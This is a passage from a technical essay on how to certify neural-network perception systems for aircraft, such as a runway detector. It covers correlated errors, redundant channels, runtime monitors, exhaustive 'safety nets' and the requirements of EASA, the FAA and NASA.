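At ten images a second, *N* is 36,000. With *p* = 10⁻³, a single-image failure is practically certain every hour. But the runway detector runs for only 75 seconds of a two-hour flight, so it processes an average of 375 images per flight hour, about a hundredth of *N*. The result of the formula for consecutive errors is also about *k* times too low, because the formula divides the hour into separate blocks of *k* outputs, but a run of errors can begin at any output.

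All three formulas assume that errors are independent, and this assumption matters far more than a factor of ten. Dalla Corte warns that successive errors may be related and offers the formulas only as a starting point for future work. The table shows how the assumption affects the calculated failure probability of a detector that misses each image with probability 10⁻³ and fails when it misses ten in a row.

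| How the misses are related | Ten particular images | Anywhere in an approach of 750 images |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻³⁰ | 7 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| After a miss, the next image is missed 90% of the time | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻² |
| One cause affects the whole approach | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

All three detectors miss the same share of images. The middle one fails on the most approaches because its runs of misses are long enough to cause a failure but short enough to be spread over many approaches. Engineers therefore can't convert an error rate per image into a failure rate per approach unless they also measure how long the runs last.

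They also can't simply space the images far enough apart to remove the correlation. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that, for cars, little correlation remains after ten metres of driving. An aircraft at 140 knots covers that distance in a seventh of a second. Three miles from the runway, the view hardly changes in that time, and the haze may last all the way down.

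### Programs that fail together

Engineers often use two or three channels instead of one. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities to get the probability that all of them fail assumes that they fail independently. The classic evidence against this assumption comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

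Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and only four failed in more than one case per 1,000. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

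The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle at one of them is zero, as well as when it is 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one problem and used small programs. They object to calculating the benefit of redundancy as if failures were independent, not to redundancy itself.

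Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tested 48 programs in three programming languages and found 429 cases of joint failure, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. That is a worthwhile gain, but the average would have been below one if failures had been independent.

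The explanation, which *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) traces to work in the 1980s by Eckhardt and Lee and by Littlewood and Miller, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. If two versions are developed separately, the chance that both fail is the average of *θ*² over all inputs, which equals

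(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term is the probability that both fail if their failures are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two separately trained runway detectors with the example detector's miss rates in each kind of weather would both miss the runway in about 29 of every million approaches, the same rate as for one detector run twice in the same weather.

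The problem is worse when two systems share a component. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes two ways of checking a satellite catalogue that both used the same table of constants, so comparing their results could never reveal an error in the table. Two runway detectors would have the same weakness if they shared a camera or were trained on the same mislabelled images.

### Two networks in place of one

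A simple way to include such effects is to divide each channel's failures into those with a common cause, which disable every channel, and those that are independent. If each channel fails with probability *p* and a share *β* of its failures has a common cause, two channels fail together with probability

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

For *p* = 10⁻³, the results are as follows.

| Share with a common cause | Two channels fail | Three channels fail |
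|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

If 10 per cent of failures are common to both channels, the pair is a hundred times as likely to fail as it would be if the channels failed independently, and adding a third channel does not correct this.

The last row is based on an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, who trained pairs of networks to recognise letters, digits and small photographs, and varied how much the two had in common. Even with separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights, the correlation between their errors stayed near 0.60. For two channels with equal and small failure probabilities, this has almost the same effect as a common share of 60 per cent, so the second network would prevent only four misses in ten. The datasets were simple academic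 ones, so the correlation for runway detectors could be quite different, but the experiment gives no reason to assume it is zero.

A special training objective reduced the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, to stand in for different sensors, worked better, though the networks were still far from independent.

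Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared the errors of different kinds of model on small photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. This suggests pairing a network with a channel that works on a different principle. The result may not carry over to accurate detectors, because the researchers trained their models quickly, on 2,000 images, without aiming for high accuracy. They also warn that models adapted from the same large pre-trained network may all inherit its flaws. Durand and colleagues' runway detector starts from publicly available pre-trained weights, and a competitor's detector might well start from the same ones.

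Different types of sensors share weaknesses too. Low sun can blind a camera and leave a radar unaffected, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that this redundancy doesn't cover. Software may freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. A calibration error can slightly misalign the sensors' measurements while each sensor still appears to work normally.

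Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving a self-driving car's perception safer than a human driver's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than a trillion euros, which is why developers turn to redundancy. The amount of testing a redundant pair needs depends on whether its two detectors can be assumed to fail independently. To support a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per approach at 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about 3,700 failure-free approaches for each detector if they can assume independence, and about three million for the pair if they can't. As Butler and Finelli argued for ordinary programs, any practical test would be too short to show that joint failures are rare.

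If an aircraft has two redundant detectors and accepts a runway that either one reports, it misses fewer runways but acts on the false detections of both.

### The framework for Xwing's runway detector

Durand and colleagues set out the steps that lead from an aircraft's hazard analysis to a tested network. The applicant defines the design domain and how often each condition occurs, and the hazard analysis determines the network's development assurance level and permitted failure probability. Verification then covers the data, the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft.

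A separate certification team keeps part of the data from every collection campaign away from the developers, and no landing may contribute images to both the training set and the certification set. The applicant records the network's architecture, weights and settings so that anyone can rebuild the exact network that passed the tests. The applicant then uses Bayesian Safety Validation to estimate the failure probability of the version converted for the aircraft's computer. If the result is too high, the applicant improves the network or narrows the design domain and repeats the steps.

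The developers trained the detector on 5,000 synthetic images and 23,442 real ones from 45 flights. They included all 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline served, so that the training data would cover any runway the detector encountered in service. On separate validation images, the detector scored 0.89 out of 1 for the boxes it drew around runways and 0.99 for the corners. These are average precision scores, which increase with more accurate placement. Unlike the verifier's estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, they can't be read as failure probabilities.

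Correlation between test images can greatly raise the upper bound on a detector's failure probability. The certification set contains 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If the detector made no mistakes on them, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ if every image counted as an independent test, but 28 per cent if each flight counted as one test.

The network's output goes through several checks before it reaches the controls. A *health monitor* looks for jumps in the estimated position and checks whether the network's confidence is high enough and whether the corners form a plausible runway. The aircraft also compares the result with its other navigation aids. Durand and colleagues give no failure probability for any of these checks, so a reader can't multiply the probabilities to get a figure for the aircraft. The checks also protect against different failures. Checking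 the shape of the corners can catch a motorway that the network has mistaken for a runway, but it can't help when the network outputs no corners.

### Monitors and their own mistakes

A tested failure probability applies only inside the operational design domain, so the aircraft needs a way to detect when it has left that domain. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the software company Daedalean, calls this detection essential for guaranteeing performance on new data.

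The simplest monitor compares measurements with fixed limits. Dalla Corte's example is a system that helps helicopters line up with a runway. Ordinary software checks that each input is within its permitted range before passing it to the network. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive such limits for a self-parking car. They use a fault tree to trace a collision back to conditions the car can measure, such as brightness and visibility in fog. A Bayesian network then combines the current readings into an estimate of how far to trust the car's object detector.

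Such limits are easy to verify but cannot detect a condition that nobody measures, such as an unfamiliar pattern of runway lights. Gariel and colleagues suggest also comparing each input with the training data and watching for objects that appear and disappear from one image to the next. In case the monitor fails, they would limit how much the network can influence the controls.

The monitor's missed detections enter the sum as follows. Suppose engineers approve the example detector for clear daylight only, and a monitor switches it off in haze and snow. Over all approaches, misses in daylight have a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁵ and misses in haze or snow 1.1 × 10⁻³. If the monitor fails to recognise a share *m* of the hazy and snowy approaches, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the probability of a miss with the detector switched on is

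9 × 10⁻⁵ + *m* × 1.1 × 10⁻³.

In the worst case, the monitor overlooks exactly those approaches on which the detector fails.

| Haze and snow not recognised | Misses per million approaches, unrelated mistakes | Misses per million, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no monitor) | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| 50% | 640 | 1,190 |
| 5% | 145 | 1,190 |
| 1% | 101 | 1,090 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 190 |

The requirement allows 1,000. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, a monitor that recognises only half of the bad weather meets this limit. In the worst case, even recognising 99 per cent of it is not enough. A separate instrument that measures visibility would probably do better than the figures in the middle column, because it would mostly miss thin haze, in which the detector still works well. A second network that uses the same camera image could come closer to the worst case.

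The monitor needs fairly few tests, because engineers can restrict them to approaches outside the domain. If it detects all of 299 such approaches drawn at random, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 per cent. Drawing a random sample is difficult, however, because "outside the domain" includes conditions that nobody has thought of.

Switching the detector off also affects the fault tree. In the satellite navigation example, an aircraft that continued landing without its camera check in haze and snow would depend on the pilot alone to catch a wrong position. Even if the pilot still overlooked only one error in ten, a wrong position would go uncaught on 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷ of approaches, a hundred times the original figure. The aircraft would therefore have to divert or use another landing aid, and every false alarm from the monitor would add to the diversions.

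### Storing the inputs that a network gets wrong

For some networks, engineers can find every error in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies two simplified collision avoidance systems, one that advises on turning and one that advises on climbing or descending. The correct advice comes from a large table calculated beforehand. A table for the full system would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space, but it makes errors.

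A *safety net* corrects the networks' errors. The researchers ran the trained networks on every entry in the table and stored each input that produced wrong advice, together with the right advice. In flight, the system checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

| | Turning advice | Climb or descend |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
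| Correct without the list | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the list | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

Both systems would fit on the flight computer, and both answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation. A system with a worse network would be just as correct, but its list would be longer. The researchers trained and tested the network on the same data. This would normally invalidate a test, but it does no harm here because the test included every input the network will receive.

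Real aircraft don't stay on the points of a grid, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest stored one. In the turning system, the stored times to closest approach include 40 and 60 seconds but nothing in between, so the system treats 52 seconds as 60. The guarantee is that the advice matches the table at the rounded point. It doesn't cover the effect of the rounding, and it relies on the table's advice being safe. An earlier safety net used formal verifiers to cover 304,000 continuous regions instead of points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single moment in the encounter.

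The real ACAS X systems are also much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network in the turning system has about 1.2 billion situations to check. At the speed they measured, one computer could check them all in less than seven hours. Storage is a greater obstacle than time, because if a network were wrong as often as in the study, its list would take up nearly 900 megabytes in the format they used. They expect a more compact format to shrink it more than tenfold.

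Checking every input can therefore replace statistics when there are few enough possible inputs to run, the right answer to each is available, and the system in flight can never give the network any other input. The network's part of the fault tree then has a failure probability of zero, but faulty sensors, rounding and hardware must be accounted for separately. A camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce far too many images to check, since the number of possible images has about 2.4 million digits. For the runway detector, exhaustive checking works only for simple software around the network, such as a monitor that compares a few measurements with fixed limits.

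## What aviation authorities ask for

When a system uses ordinary software, engineers enter failure probabilities for the hardware and sensors in a fault tree, but not for the program itself. They rely on development assurance to make mistakes in the program unlikely. For neural networks, the European authority EASA also asks applicants to estimate how often the network fails in each way that matters to safety. This request is in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Where the safety assessment uses probabilities, the estimate must be cautious.

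An EASA concept paper lists objectives that the agency expects to turn into rules, with suggested ways of meeting them, so that applicants can prepare. Before they become rules, EASA can apply these objectives to individual aircraft projects through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for a novel design. According to its 2023 roadmap, EASA was already doing this with its first two concept papers.

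### From test results to a failure probability

Under EASA's suggested method, the applicant first lists the ways the network can fail. For the runway detector, these would include missing a runway, reporting one that isn't there and misplacing a runway's corners. The applicant chooses a performance measure for each kind of failure, converts the measured result into a failure probability, and adds a margin because the network may do worse in service than in testing. The applicant then works out how the surrounding software changes that probability, for instance by rejecting implausible corners. Finally, the applicant looks for conditions in which errors are concentrated, such as haze, and either restricts the network's use in those conditions or changes the system.

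This rules out relying only on scores such as average precision, which Durand and colleagues report for Xwing's detector. EASA acknowledges that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. It also warns that the resulting error rates are averages, so a good overall figure can hide poor performance in snow.

If a design depends on two items failing independently, EASA wants the applicant to check that their errors are uncorrelated. It does not say how many tests this takes, although joint failures are usually too rare to measure in a practical test.

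### Generalisation bounds

The margin for worse performance in service comes from a *generalisation bound*, a limit on the gap between a network's error rate in development and its error rate on new data from the same domain. EASA asks applicants to state this bound in numbers and later check it against the test data.

One way to get a bound is from learning theory, without any test data. In the version that EASA gives as an example, a network trained on *N* examples has, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a gap smaller than

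√{[*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N*}.

The *VC dimension*, *d*, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the model could learn every possible combination of yes and no answers, and it is usually very large for neural networks. Even if *d* were only 1,000, the 28,442 images used to train Xwing's detector would guarantee only that the gap is below about 38 percentage points, with *δ* at 5 per cent. Guaranteeing a gap below 10⁻³ would take about 17 billion images.

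In a joint study, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing AI for aircraft, also found that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that the study also introduced *learning assurance*. This is EASA's extension of development assurance to the data and the training process.

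The alternative is to calculate the bound from a large, separate test set, and then the network's complexity doesn't matter. The figure of 2,995 approaches without a miss comes from this kind of calculation. EASA doesn't prescribe a formula, though Hoeffding's inequality would require about 500 times as many approaches for the same bound. The objective on bounds doesn't set a value for *δ*, so the applicant has to propose the confidence level too.

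### Test data and robustness

EASA asks for three separate sets of data. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions, and keep the test set for the final check. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two. Xwing's rule that images from the same landing may not be used for both training and certification is stricter, because successive images from one landing are different data points but look almost the same.

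Test data should ideally come from real operations, with synthetic data added where real data is hard to collect, for example at the limits of what the aircraft can do. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if the network does badly and they change the data or the training. Reusing the old set carries the same danger as retraining the runway detector on its misses and repeating the old test.

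Under the definition of *representative*, data should be sampled independently and "according to the right distribution", which is close to a description of random testing. For simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests of whether the data match that distribution. It considers these tests too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background, and suggests also using a program that learns to tell whether a set of images comes from the intended domain. According to research that EASA commissioned, applicants need several methods and considerable expert judgement to assess whether the data are complete.

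Applicants should also evaluate performance for every pair of operating parameters, because comparing one parameter at a time could overlook missing combinations.

EASA distinguishes *stability* from *robustness*. A stable network copes with ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise. A robust one copes with adverse conditions, such as snow, fog, inputs from outside the design domain, and images altered to cause errors. The applicant decides what level of stability is acceptable, but the size of the disturbances should match what the aircraft will encounter. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness, although so far they cover only the neighbourhood of individual inputs. Stability and robustness tests mostly use deliberately chosen inputs, so their failure counts cannot be used directly in a fault tree.

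### Which networks EASA will consider

The 2024 guidance limits both how critical a network may be and how it may learn.

| How the network learns | Development assurance levels open to it |
|---|---|
| From labelled examples (supervised) | C and D |
| From unlabelled data (unsupervised) | D |
| By trial and error with rewards (reinforcement) | Not yet covered |
| Continuously, while in service | Not accepted |

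EASA says it excludes levels A and B because there is little operating experience and nobody has yet found accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. In Durand and colleagues' illustrative analysis, a missed runway is a major failure condition, so a supervised runway detector could be considered for approval at level C. A network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by itself would need level B or A, so it would be excluded. Ordinary practice sometimes lets engineers reduce an item's level when independent items back each other up, but EASA doesn't allow this for a network or the software packaged with it.

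A separate scale measures how much authority the AI has. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act while the person supervises and can override it. The 2024 guidance covers only these two levels and leaves Level 3, in which the system acts with little or no supervision, for later guidance.

The official documents do not identify any neural network approved for use on an aircraft. In March 2024, EASA still described the first approvals as being in the future. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, describes AI assistance for aircrew as something that developers are exploring, and names no approved system. Some networks might have been approved inside larger products without being mentioned, but applicants have no published precedent showing how much statistical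 evidence was enough.

### European rules in preparation

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025. They respond to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. Under the terms of reference, EASA will base the work on its 2024 concept paper, so that paper is a reasonable guide to what the rules will require.

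Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) dates this phase of the work from 2024 to 2027 and includes visual landing among the uses EASA is considering.

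In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters, the draft would let applicants reduce the assurance level by one if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The draft would also let developers gather data in "shadow operations", in which a system such as a runway detector runs on ordinary flights without influencing the aircraft. Each landing would add a real trial to the detector's record, but the flights would have to match the profile for which the applicant wanted approval.

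### The joint industry standard

The American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. It will be published as both ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA plans to use it as a source of accepted ways to meet the agency's objectives, so delays to the standard also affect applicants.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025. At that time, a EUROCAE page gave a publication target of the end of 2025, while SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and a study of what reinforcement learning would require are due by June 2027.

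The working group's secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products, which argued in its 2004 patent application for testing neural networks at random.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The American authority, the FAA, set out its approach in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Unlike EASA's roadmap, it does not predict when particular uses of AI will arrive, according to Weitering's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024).

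The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that an adapting system may get worse and lose its original safety.

The FAA accepts that traditional design assurance cannot establish the safety of machine-learning systems, according to *Technical Discipline*, the web page of its chief adviser for machine learning. In 2024, Urban Air Mobility News reported, the agency planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and to discuss a route to certification early. It also expected to be directly involved in AI projects because of their novelty. An American applicant should therefore try to agree with the FAA on the operational profile, the number of tests and the confidence level before testing begins.

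The FAA has since held technical meetings with industry, including the one in August 2025 where the standards bodies presented their draft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It evaluates current verification methods and finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

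### NASA's list of evidence

Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, compiled a list of relevant evidence for NASA, intended to help the FAA and industry write their guidance. It concentrates on feedforward networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, like the runway detector. The evidence falls into six groups:

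- requirements, including safety limits and the intended operating conditions
- the model's performance and complexity, and the choice of learning algorithm
- proof that the network performs as required during development, after training and after conversion into the program that will run on the aircraft
- the details needed to carry out that conversion
- integration of the network into the larger system
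- verification and validation of all of the above

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as something produced during development, together with a statement that someone can check. By that definition, a log of 2,995 simulated approaches becomes evidence only when the engineers add a claim, such as "no runway missed", that a reviewer can check against the log.

Much of this agrees with EASA's guidance, which also calls for representative data, performance checks at the same three stages and evidence that the network can handle new inputs. EASA goes further by asking for a numerical generalisation bound and by linking test results to the probabilities in the safety assessment. NASA's report gives more help with tools, including SYSAI's maps of safe conditions. The report deliberately leaves open how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of criticality, so an applicant cannot use it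 to determine whether 3,000 tests are enough or 30,000 are needed.

### A checklist for a statistical test report

A reader can judge a test report by checking eight items. The third column lists what EASA asks for in its 2024 guidance, and the last column lists what the applicant still has to decide.

| Item | What the report should state | What EASA asks for | What it leaves to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
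| Failure definition | What counts as a failure and as one trial | A list of failure modes, with measures of how often they occur | Whether a trial is an image or an approach, and how long a miss must last |
| Operational profile | How often each condition occurs, and the source of each figure | Ranges, dependencies and data that follow the right distribution | Where the distribution comes from, and how wrong it might be |
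| Sampling method | How testers drew the cases, and any weights | Independent samples and a separate test set | The sampling scheme, and how to treat related images |
| Frozen version | Exactly which network the testers ran, and on what computer | Version control, and a repeat of the performance test after conversion | How far the converted network may differ from the original |
| Oracle errors | How often the oracle overlooks failures or raises false alarms | Checks on labels, and an allowance for noise in the data | How to measure the oracle's error rates |
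| Stopping rule | The planned number of tests and permitted failures, and every run made | A warning that changes may require a new test set | When to stop, and whether to allow extensions |
| Bound and confidence | The upper bound, its confidence level and the formula | A cautious failure estimate and a generalisation bound | The formula and the confidence level |
| Unproved assumptions | What must be true for the bound to hold | Validation of assumptions, and checks in service | How much doubt about them is acceptable |

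EASA's objectives are weakest on the stopping rule, which determines when a test ends. A developer could use a new test set for each version and still extend a test after every miss until the detector passed. An authority can prevent this by having the developer register the test plan beforehand and report every run, including failed ones.

The checklist is most useful when a result looks good. Suppose a detector was correct on 99.9 per cent of 3,000 images, which seems to meet a limit of 10⁻³. It missed three images, so even if the images were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability would be 2.6 × 10⁻³. If the images came from only 30 landings and all three misses occurred on one of them, counting each landing as a trial would raise the bound to about 15 per cent. Neither bound accounts for faulty labels or an unrealistic mix of weather.

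In a complete report on the runway detector, the engineers would name the frozen version, state that the testers ran it on the aircraft's own computer, and define a miss, for example as three seconds without a detection during the last three miles. If checks had shown that the oracle overlooks up to 1 per cent of misses, the engineers would have planned 3,025 approaches instead of 2,995. If they then recorded no misses, they could claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ at 95 per cent confidence.

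The report would still have to list what the test did not establish. The claim depends on the simulator producing the same misses as real flight and on the profile giving the right share of haze and snow. EASA asks applicants to plan for such doubts by deciding which data the aircraft will record in service and setting thresholds that show when an assumption no longer holds. For the detector, one threshold could be set on the share of approaches in snow.
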